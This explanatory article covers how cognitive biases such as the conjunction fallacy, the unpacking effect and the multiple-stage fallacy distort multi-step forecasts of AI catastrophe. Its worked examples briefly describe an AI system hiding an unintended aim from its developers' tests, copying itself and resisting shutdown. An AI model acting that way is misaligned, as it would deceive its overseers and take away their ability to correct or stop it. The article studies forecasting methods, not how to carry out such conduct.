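# Cognitive biases in forecasting long multi-step AI risk scenarios

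## What is a multi-step AI risk forecast, and how can bias in it be detected?

A multi-step AI risk forecast estimates how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe. The forecaster splits the catastrophe into the events, or stages, that would have to happen along the way, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. The final stage is usually an existential catastrophe, a term that writers define in different ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes three outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilization's future, which people could in principle live through in material comfort. A personal estimate of the probability of such an outcome is called "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for making this estimate.

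Some published estimates come from AI risk researchers who write out the stages and defend a number for each. Machine-learning researchers who answer surveys usually give a single number for the whole outcome, without stating any steps they have in mind. Superforecasters, people selected for accurate past forecasts (mostly on questions resolving within about two years), have also estimated these risks, notably in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its first results appeared in Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. It is hard to know which group to trust more, because AI researchers know the subject but have no particular training in forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but have no particular expertise in AI. In a report for the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence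 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other.

### Stages and the chain rule

A hypothetical scenario might have three stages, all before 2050. First, a company builds an AI system that can run the company's research without human help. Next, that system pursues an aim its developers did not intend, and the company's tests miss this. Finally, every attempt to shut the system down fails, and people permanently lose control of their future.

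Suppose a forecaster gives the first stage a probability of 50%. The forecaster might then put the probability that by 2050 such a system will exist and have an undetected aim of its own at 10%. On the same beliefs, the probability that the system has such an aim, if it does exist, is 20%. The 20% is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened. It is written P(B | A) and equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). The gap is wider for the third stage, which has a probability of 5% on its own, because the first two stages probably won't both happen, but 50% if they do.

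The chain rule says which of these figures to multiply:

P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁ and … and Sₙ₋₁)

Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. A forecaster who multiplied the stand-alone probabilities would get 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That is twenty times too low, because each of the three figures includes the chance that the company never builds the system.

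The rule works even when the stages depend on one another, but the forecaster has to imagine a world in which the earlier stages have already happened and ask what else would be true there. A system that got past the company's tests is probably better at deception than its developers believed, which makes a failed shutdown more likely. But a frightening near miss along the way might have led governments to impose tighter controls, which makes a failed shutdown less likely. A forecaster can misjudge the net effect in either direction.

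Real chains tend to be longer. Sienicki and Sienicki sketch one that starts with an AI-related hazard, followed by real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a civilization-scale catastrophe, failed recovery and the final outcome. They assign no probabilities to it, and they insist that each transition needs its own argument.

Small biases matter in long forecasts mainly because they compound when the probabilities of the stages are multiplied. Ten stages at 90% each give a total probability of about 35%. At 95% each the total is about 60%, and at 85% it is only about 20%. A bias of five percentage points would go unnoticed in any single answer, but over ten stages it changes the total by a factor of about 1.7.

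### Chains and alternative routes

A forecast built as a chain of events is a conjunctive model, meaning that the outcome occurs only if every event happens. In a disjunctive model, any one of several events is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of each from the AI debate. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions to all be met, while the AI safety researcher Nate Soares treats the danger as a set of conditions, any one of which could be enough.

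A chain is at most as probable as its least probable stage, whereas an outcome with several routes is at least as probable as its most probable route. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%, which is 100% minus the 35% above. Here, though, independence has to be assumed or argued for, because overlap between routes matters in the same way as dependence between stages. If the ten routes always occurred together, the chance would be 10%, and if no two could occur together, it would be 100%.

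Most serious models mix the two forms. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Both routes begin with transformative AI (p₁) and an AI takeover (p₂). They then split according to whether the AI is well aligned with human interests and whether it is corrigible (open to correction). Each route is a chain of steps, and the factor (1 − p₃) keeps the second route from overlapping with the first, so their probabilities can be added.

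Forecasters have some choice about which form to start from, and people disagree about it. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith for framing his breakdown around what it takes to avoid a catastrophe, rather than what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer suspects that this framing leads readers to low estimates. This is a claim about how people will respond, so it needs evidence.

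### Looking for bias without a score

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, adopt a definition on which a cognitive bias reliably distorts people's picture of the world compared with some aspect of objective reality. This comparison is easy for weather forecasts, because one can take the days on which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain and check whether it rained on about 70% of them. The match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

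Nothing like it is available for an AI catastrophe, which has not happened and can happen at most once. Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem with forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, where nobody has a track record on the question itself. Waiting would not help much either, because a catastrophe could still happen if its probability was 5%, and a century could pass safely if it was 40%. The size of a forecast alone is therefore not evidence of bias. A critic who calls 40% hysterical or 0.1% complacent still has to explain where the forecaster went wrong.

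Psychologists have faced this problem in other areas. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) distinguish two "gold standards" for a judgment: correspondence with the truth, and coherence, meaning that a person's answers, taken together, obey the rules of probability and logic. When those standards can't be applied, they use "silver standards", such as giving similar answers to comparable questions and different answers to different ones. For AI risk, four kinds of evidence are available.

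The most direct sign of bias is incoherence among one person's own answers. If someone's stage probabilities multiply to 20% but they put the whole scenario at 5%, at least one of their answers is wrong. The same is true if they rate extinction from AI as more likely than extinction from any cause. The inconsistency does not show which answer to change, and coherent answers can still be wrong. However, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, cite recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate.

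An experimenter can also test whether forecasts change with details that should not matter. One way is to divide a group at random, ask each half the same question in different words or after showing it a different irrelevant number, and compare the average answers. Random assignment means that, apart from chance, the halves have the same evidence, so any sizable gap must come from the presentation. The gap does not show which half is nearer the truth. The experimenter also has to be sure that both versions describe the same event, because a change of wording can change the event. A person who gives the same probability for catastrophe by 2035 and by 2100 probably has the opposite problem of ignoring something that should matter a good deal.

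Predictable drift over time is a subtler sign of bias. A forecaster who gives a probability of 10% today and fully expects to give 20% next year should raise the forecast now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. But a long run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove bias, as *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) explains. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over them. There is a 1% chance that it happens in the first year, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and a 99% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the forecast to about 9.1%. The average is still 10%, but an observer would almost certainly see the forecast fall in the first year, and would probably see it fall again in the second.

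A better test of drift uses the whole path of a person's beliefs. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove that for a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). A forecaster who goes from 10% to 30% and back to 10% has accumulated movement of 0.08 but is as uncertain as before. One such swing proves little, because the equality holds only on average. Repeated swings across many questions suggest that the forecaster is overreacting to news.

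The remaining evidence comes from errors on related questions that have resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 short-run questions from the XPT. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but this doesn't by itself show that they underestimated the risk of catastrophe. Faster progress makes the early stages of most chains more likely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether safeguards fail or whether people recover control. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk, so the better short-run forecasters did not clearly favor higher or lower estimates of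 that risk.

### Earlier catalogues of biases

Writers were listing the biases that might distort such judgments well before anyone could run these checks on AI forecasts. The best-known list is *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI. He reviewed findings from the psychology of judgment, including availability (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind), overconfidence and the neglect of scale, and considered what each would mean for estimates of human extinction. Nearly all of the evidence came from other subjects, such as causes of death, dice, bets and students' thesis deadlines, and Yudkowsky wrote that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks yet existed. He also acknowledged that he had once given a 90% chance that AI would be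 developed between 2005 and 2025, and had come to regard that statement as gibberish.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, was more selective in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, which he drafted in 2018 as part of a longer research agenda and published later. By 2018, many experiments on bias had failed to replicate, so he chose effects that had held up well. One is the illusion of control, people's tendency to overrate their influence over outcomes, for which he cites a meta-analysis of 53 experiments. Others are optimism about one's own exposure to harm and the tendency to stick with a failing project. His list is therefore better supported than most, but it focuses on how developers might miss a danger. Critch set overestimation aside because it did not appear to be holding back AI development.

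Roy-Stang and Davies cover the widest range of biases. They drew on existing lists, including Yudkowsky's, kept the biases that seemed relevant to AI safety, and dropped those with less convincing evidence or no meaningful AI example. Many of these biases could make AI seem either more or less dangerous than it is. For example, a film about killer robots could exaggerate the danger, while a cheerful film about AI could understate it. For many of the biases, they propose an experiment to test whether the bias affects judgments about AI at all, which suggests that much of this was still conjecture in 2025.

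A laboratory finding like this is a reason to look for an error in AI forecasts, and it suggests the error's direction. It does not establish how large the error is, or that researchers who have thought about a question for years make the same mistakes as students answering in a few minutes. Roy-Stang and Davies also note that psychologists have named more than 200 biases, so a critic can find one to fit any estimate. Yudkowsky saw this danger and advised addressing an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing their psychology.

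A single well-documented finding can support opposite conclusions about whether people overestimate AI risk. Yudkowsky reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that seven events at 90% will all occur, which is 48%, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events at 10% will occur, which is 52%. He treated extinction as the second kind of case because it has many possible causes, so he expected people to underestimate its probability. Roy-Stang and Davies apply the same reasoning to losing control of AI, and add that people may overestimate the chance that everything needed for safe AGI goes right. But a detailed catastrophe scenario also requires several events to all occur, so the same evidence suggests that people will overestimate its probability.

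## Do detailed stories and long lists of routes push estimates up?

The conjunction rule is that adding a condition to an event can never make it more likely, so a chain is never more probable than its least probable stage. Someone who judges two events together to be more probable than one of them alone commits the conjunction fallacy. A reader would commit it by judging a detailed story of an AI catastrophe more probable than the bare claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. The classic evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems.

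### Stories with added detail

Their best-known problem describes Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who majored in philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Among 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller, as did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had all taken advanced courses in probability.

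Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the problem once both statements appeared on the same list, so they made the relation between the two more and more obvious. Of 142 students who saw only those two statements, 85% still chose the longer one. When the researchers reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, 57% still rated it as less likely. When they asked which statement people would rather bet on, 56% still chose the longer one. Among 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, most answered correctly, but 36% still made the error.

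The proposed explanation is representativeness, which means that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a picture they already have in mind. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. One group's average ranking of the statements by probability was almost identical to another group's ranking by resemblance, with a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

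In forecasts, the added detail is more often a cause of the predicted event. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely than the first, but 58% chose it. When the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, so that age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29%.

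The result closest to AI forecasting comes from a 1982 congress in Istanbul, where 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of various events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. The gaps were smaller on other questions. Students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood.

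Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together. A break in relations is quite likely if the Soviet Union has invaded Poland, and this high conditional probability raises the estimate for the whole story. In terms of the chain rule, the forecasters gave too little weight to how unlikely the invasion was. The same thing could happen to someone reading about an AI system that deceives its developers, copies itself to other computers and then resists shutdown. Each step seems likely once the reader has accepted the one before, so the reader may overestimate the probability of the whole story.

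The Istanbul result is limited in two ways. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, and the gap between the two figures does not show which was wrong. The invasion story may have made 0.47% too high, or 0.14% may have been too low because the analysts who saw the bare question had not thought of a plausible way for relations to collapse. In the second case, the right response would be to raise the estimate for the bare outcome. Tversky and Kahneman allow for errors of both kinds. They also built their problems to produce the fallacy, so their percentages do not show how often it occurs in ordinary forecasting.

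People can overrate a chain of events even without a story. In Bar-Hillel (1973), *On the subjective probability of compound events*, participants chose between two gambles. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each marble back before the next draw. Most people preferred the seven draws, even though these gave them a 48% chance of winning instead of 50%. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number already in view, here the 90%, and do not adjust far enough. Because the two chances differ by only two percentage points, the result shows the direction of the error but little about its size. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of the stages avoids this mistake.

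### Do people misread the question?

Many critics have replied that the participants understood probability well enough but read the questions differently from the researchers. Seeing "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist", a sensible reader might take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. They might also take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "worth mentioning". Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, examined four of the original tasks in light of the ordinary rules of conversation. They argue that the answers are fallacious only if people take the shorter statement to include the longer one.

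Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated several of these objections. In one study, practicing physicians ranked how likely various symptoms were in a patient with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% rated an unusual symptom together with a common one, such as partial paralysis with shortness of breath, as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. When asked, 60 of 62 said they had not assumed that a symptom listed alone was the patient's only one. Another test avoided both "and" and "probable". Participants could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most, including 65% of those playing for real money, chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one.

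The psychologist Ralph Hertwig examined how people interpret the word "and". In probability theory, it requires both things to be true, but someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting people who are either. Hertwig asked students in Munich how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit various descriptions. Their average estimate was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who judged the "and" version, 30% asked, unprompted, which meaning of the word was intended.

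Kahneman did not believe that this explained the effect. He and Hertwig agreed to test it together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in what they called an adversarial collaboration. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought would remove the ambiguity. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the effect would survive it. In Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit one of the descriptions. The experiments also varied how many unrelated categories, such as high school teachers, the student had to estimate alongside it. The average estimates were as follows:

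| Description | One other category | No other category | Five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Wording with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Wording with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Wording with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Kahneman's prediction held when students also judged other categories, and Hertwig's held when they judged a description by itself. Both men accepted that comparing categories makes the error more likely, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman argued that comparison leads people to think about typical examples, whereas seeing a description on its own lets them notice what the words imply. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra categories had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers, from 21.4 to 14.3, while the "and are" estimate had hardly changed. A conjunction effect can therefore appear because the simple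 event looks less likely beside other categories, even if estimates of the detailed event don't rise.

Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. FORRT's replication atlas lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. The effect appeared again for Linda, and the results did not support the idea that an ambiguous "and" caused it. But it did not appear for James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists, whom participants judged as a possible artist, a possible Republican or both. Misreading is therefore a poor general explanation of the fallacy, but the fallacy is less universal than the early percentages suggest. It depends on the character or story, and on whether people are comparing it with something else.

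### Splitting an outcome into routes

A list of routes to catastrophe can raise estimates in a different way. It spells out how the same event could happen, without adding conditions. "A catastrophe caused by AI" and "a catastrophe caused by AI through an engineered pandemic, a war, a takeover or any other route" describe the same event, so they should receive the same probability. The unpacking effect occurs when people give the longer description a higher probability.

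Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain the effect by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually find less support for a general description than for its listed parts added together, because the list brings to mind possibilities they would otherwise overlook or underrate. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster's support is 10 for "an AI catastrophe" and 90 for "no AI catastrophe", which gives a 10% probability of catastrophe. If naming three routes to catastrophe raises its support to 15, the probability becomes 15/105, or about 14%. If someone instead lists ways a catastrophe might be avoided, such as regulation,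 better safety methods and slower progress, and this raises the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 120, the probability falls to 10/130, or about 8%. Tversky and Koehler found shifts in both directions in their experiments.

They also found that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite tend to add up to 100%, while their probabilities for three or more competing possibilities tend to add up to more. People might take a question about a specific possibility as a hint that it is common, so the researchers asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples with as many children as the last digit of that person's phone number. The estimates still summed to more than 100%, even though the digit was clearly not a hint. The excess was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities.

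A similar pattern can appear in what people will pay for insurance. Yudkowsky describes a study of business students who were about to fly to Bangkok. One group would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, while another would pay $13.90 for insurance on the flights in both directions. A third group would pay $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip, including both flights. No student saw all three offers, so none had the chance to notice that the students valued the broadest cover least.

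Leaving possibilities off a list has the opposite effect. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches. Other participants saw a version with some branches missing. They should have moved all the cases from those branches to "all other problems", but they moved too few. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake as students, although they knew about the missing faults. Splitting one branch into two also increased the total share that people gave it.

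Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for the missing cases. They concluded that the main problem was availability, meaning that people do not easily think of causes they cannot see on the page. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to added to the problem. Knowledge of the subject seems to help. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust enough for the missing branches.

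These results don't favor long or short lists in general. The full diagram may lead people to overrate rare faults, but the shortened one clearly leads them to underrate real ones. Unpacking does not always raise estimates either. Wisniewski and colleagues compared typical examples of an event with atypical ones and found no sign of the increase that support theory predicts. Spelling out atypical examples lowered the probability people gave to the whole event. If this applies to AI, padding a list with far-fetched routes could weaken the case for concern, because readers would think of those routes when they judge the overall risk.

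In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which political experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The possible outcomes were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to no more than one, but after the exercises they added up to more. The inflation was greater among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many different ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, even though the foxes had the better forecasting records. Their willingness to take many possibilities seriously usually helped them, but it led them to overestimate when they were given a long series of possibilities to consider.

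### Applying the findings to AI

None of these experiments included questions about AI. Professional forecasters, physicians, mechanics and political experts each showed at least one of the errors, so AI experts are probably not immune. But someone who writes out the stages of a scenario and calculates the result is not relying on intuition alone, and Tversky and Kahneman thought that breaking a problem down and calculating gives some protection.

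The charge that long lists inflate AI risk applies mainly to disjunctive arguments, such as Soares's view that any one of several conditions could be enough for a catastrophe. An advocate might describe ten independent routes and estimate each at 1%. The chance that at least one occurs is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Suppose that 1% is correct, but that concentrating on each route in turn leads the forecaster to put it at 3%. The total becomes

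1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

Neither 1% nor 3% looks extreme, and most readers would have no strong view about which is right. A threefold error is also plausible, since the two groups of forecasters in Istanbul differed by about that much. But that gap came from one question about Cold War diplomacy, so it can't be used to correct AI estimates.

Overrating every route in a list of independent routes threefold raises the total at most threefold, and here by a factor of about 2.7, whereas errors in a chain multiply. Counting too many routes is a bigger problem. If the advocate splits each of the ten routes into three variants and gives every variant 1%, the total is again about 26%, although the list contains no new dangers. People often treat 1% as the smallest probability worth writing down, so they can easily make this mistake without noticing. An advocate who splits a route should also split its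 probability among the variants.

Treating routes as independent when they tend to occur together also inflates the total. An AI system that could engineer a pandemic might also be able to attack power grids, and a failure of oversight could make both more likely. Ten routes at 1% each give a total of 9.6% if they are independent, but only 1% if they always occur together. A critic can point out this modeling error without appealing to psychology.

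But people also tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several events will happen, a bias that Yudkowsky applied to extinction and that pushes estimates down. Bar-Hillel's participants preferred a single 50% chance to seven attempts at a 10% chance. This suggests that someone who hears about ten routes at 1% each and guesses the total by feel will probably guess less than 9.6%. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the chance of each draw and combined the chances badly, whereas people in unpacking experiments have to judge the components themselves and tend to overrate them. A forecaster who estimates each route intuitively but combines them with the formula corrects only the combining error, so any overrating of the routes still raises the total.

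The fault-tree experiments are the other main reason to expect underestimates. A skeptic who considers only one route, such as an AI system seizing power, and finds it implausible may give too little weight to routes that nobody has mentioned. Asking for an estimate of "all other routes" only partly fixes this, because the mechanics were given such a category and still gave it too little weight.

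Detailed stories need a different correction. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asks readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to a prediction. The exact sequence of events in a long narrative such as *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development, must be less probable than the broad outcome it leads to. For the same reason, disproving one detail doesn't rule out the outcome. If a critic shows that an AI company would never make a particular mistake, the same outcome could still come about in other ways.

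Reassuring stories are open to the same objection. Yudkowsky describes someone who dismisses the danger of war with nanotechnology because a UN commission will develop the technology first, stop it from spreading until there is a defense against every attack, and keep doing so indefinitely. Every part of that plan has to work, and its detail could make it seem more dependable than it is. Someone might likewise argue that AI will be safe because developers will detect bad aims, governments will cooperate and shutdown controls will hold. That argument has the same structure if safety depends on all three. If any one of them would be enough, the argument is instead a list of independent safeguards, and the likely error is to overrate each one and so underestimate the risk.

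Tversky and Kahneman warn that relying on scenarios favors outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally probable outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. For AI, this could mean that people give too much weight to one polished account of a takeover and too little to the many unrelated accidents that could happen. It could also lead them to trust a well-constructed safety plan too much. Writing down every stage and multiplying the probabilities would expose the weak points in either story, but Yudkowsky argues that this method makes the final probability too low, a bias he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy".

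## Does multiplying stage probabilities give answers that are too low?

Yudkowsky's main example comes from American politics. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. The stages were a "free-for-all", heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, delegate accumulation, and an "endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2%.

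By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied only 25% at that point, because two stages remained and he had given each a 50% chance. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's argument, treats this gap as the real sign of a mistake. Trump's nomination alone does not show that 2% was too low, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But a forecaster who imagined Trump surviving four stages should have realized that he would by then be a much stronger candidate than he had looked in August.

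The comparison is a little unfair to Silver. His 25% had to cover every way Trump might have survived four stages, including narrow escapes, whereas market prices reflected how well Trump had actually done. Silver did conclude that his forecast had been too low. Morris (2016) reports that Silver was still giving Trump only 12% or 13% in early January and published a long postmortem in May. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses Silver's suggestion that the starting estimate should have been 10% to 12%. Six stages with a probability of about 69% each multiply to 11%, so a moderate error at every stage could explain the whole shortfall.

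Silver also attributed his error to never having built a real statistical model, and Wang, a neuroscientist who also forecasts elections, agreed. On this account, Silver's guesses were poor because he ignored data that already pointed to Trump. A single guess at Trump's overall chance might have been just as low, so the case does not show that multiplication was to blame.

Yudkowsky argues that people who multiply stage probabilities tend to make three errors. They fail to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages having happened, they avoid probabilities near 100%, and they leave out routes that skip a stage.

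### Failing to condition on earlier stages

Suppose that a chain has six stages and that the world is one of two kinds, each equally likely. In a favorable world every stage has a 95% chance, and in an unfavorable world every stage has a 35% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of world this is should give each stage, taken alone, the average of 65%. Multiplying six of those gives about 7.5%. The true chance of all six is

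½ × 0.95⁶ + ½ × 0.35⁶ ≈ 37%

which is almost five times higher.

The difference arises because each success is evidence that the world is favorable. If the first stage happens, the chance that the world is favorable rises from 50% to 73%, so the second stage has a 79% chance. The conditional probabilities for the remaining stages are 88%, 92%, 94% and 95%, and multiplying all six gives the correct 37%. In an AI forecast, the unknown fact might be how hard it is to give a powerful system the aims its developers want. If early attempts fail, the problem is probably hard, and later attempts are more likely to fail too.

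Yudkowsky suspects that even people who know this rule apply it too weakly, changing their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than they would if they saw it happen. Later experiments support this. In *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024), a computer picked one of two bags at random and drew a ball from it. The 450 participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and they estimated the probability that the computer had picked each bag. Those who saw the ball's color first missed the correct answer by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Those who had to say what they would believe if the ball were a particular color missed by about 11 points and moved their beliefs less. A third group, who considered both colors in advance, missed by 9.6 points. Only one of 38 academic economists had predicted that considering both colors in advance would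 make people less accurate.

*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) found a similar problem in a voting experiment. Between 50% and 80% of participants behaved suboptimally, depending on the feedback they received, mainly because they had trouble drawing information from hypothetical events.

The experiment with the bags also gives a rough idea of how large the error might be. Aina and colleagues describe how strongly people respond to evidence with an exponent, α. When two possibilities start out equally likely,

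odds after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^α

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has an α of 1. Participants had an average α of 0.76 when they saw the ball and 0.63 when they imagined one color. In the six-stage example, a forecaster with an α of 0.76 would get about 32%, and one with an α of 0.63 would get about 29%. Both answers are below the correct 37%, but they are much closer to it than the 7.5% that someone who doesn't condition at all would get. People forecasting AI risk could do worse than the participants, because nobody tells them how strong their imagined evidence is.

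The error also depends on how the stages are related. If two stages each have a 50% chance when considered separately, but the second falls to 20% once the first has happened, the chance of both is 10%. A forecaster who ignores the connection gets 25%, which is too high. This could happen when the first stage is a near miss that leads to tighter controls.

### Avoiding probabilities near 100%

Six stages that each have a 90% chance multiply to 53%, but a cautious forecaster who reports 80% for each gets 26%. The problem grows with the number of stages. Someone who divides an event with a 90% chance into 24 equally likely stages has to give each one 99.6% to get the right answer. Giving each one 95% produces 29%. Few people would be comfortable assigning 99.6% to a claim about the future of AI. A skeptic who wants a low answer therefore has a reason to keep adding stages, as Yudkowsky points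 out.

Arbital warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this error. In late March, the market gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination, which implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. A reader who knows that events called 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time would be tempted to lower both figures.

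Multiplying stage probabilities can also give an answer that is too high if the forecaster is overconfident at each stage. If a forecaster says 90% at each of six stages and such events happen 80% of the time, the product is 53% when it should be 26%. Excess caution causes an equally large error in the other direction when a forecaster says 80% for events that happen 90% of the time.

Pulling estimates toward 50% can also make the product too high, if the stages are truly unlikely. Six stages at 10% each have a one-in-a-million chance of all happening, but a forecaster who reports 20% for each gets a product 64 times higher. When the stages are equally likely, the pull lowers the product only if each stage really has more than a 50% chance. The whole chain then has a chance above 1.6% for six stages, or above about 0.1% for ten. Someone who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% therefore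 has good reason to expect this bias to lower a six-stage estimate, while someone who thinks it is one in a million should expect the bias to raise it. Anyone who argues that the bias makes AI risk look too small is partly assuming that the risk is not tiny.

### Leaving out routes that skip a stage

Trump won enough delegates in the primaries to avoid the convention fight in Silver's last stage. Suppose that a candidate who has passed the first four stages has a 50% chance of winning outright, and that if this fails, there is a 50% chance of winning at the convention instead. The total is

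0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

If the forecaster treats both events as necessary, the answer is 25%. These figures match the market's and the one Silver's stages implied, but only as an illustration. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes the original wording, in which Yudkowsky says this error does not seem to have been critical in Silver's case.

This question can matter a great deal in forecasts about AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates the chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It uses ten stages, each conditional on the earlier ones. The first five cover advances in algorithms, training, computing costs, robots, and chip and power production, and their probabilities multiply to about 1%. The other five are the chances that regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression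 do not derail progress. These multiply to about 38%, which brings the overall estimate to 0.4%.

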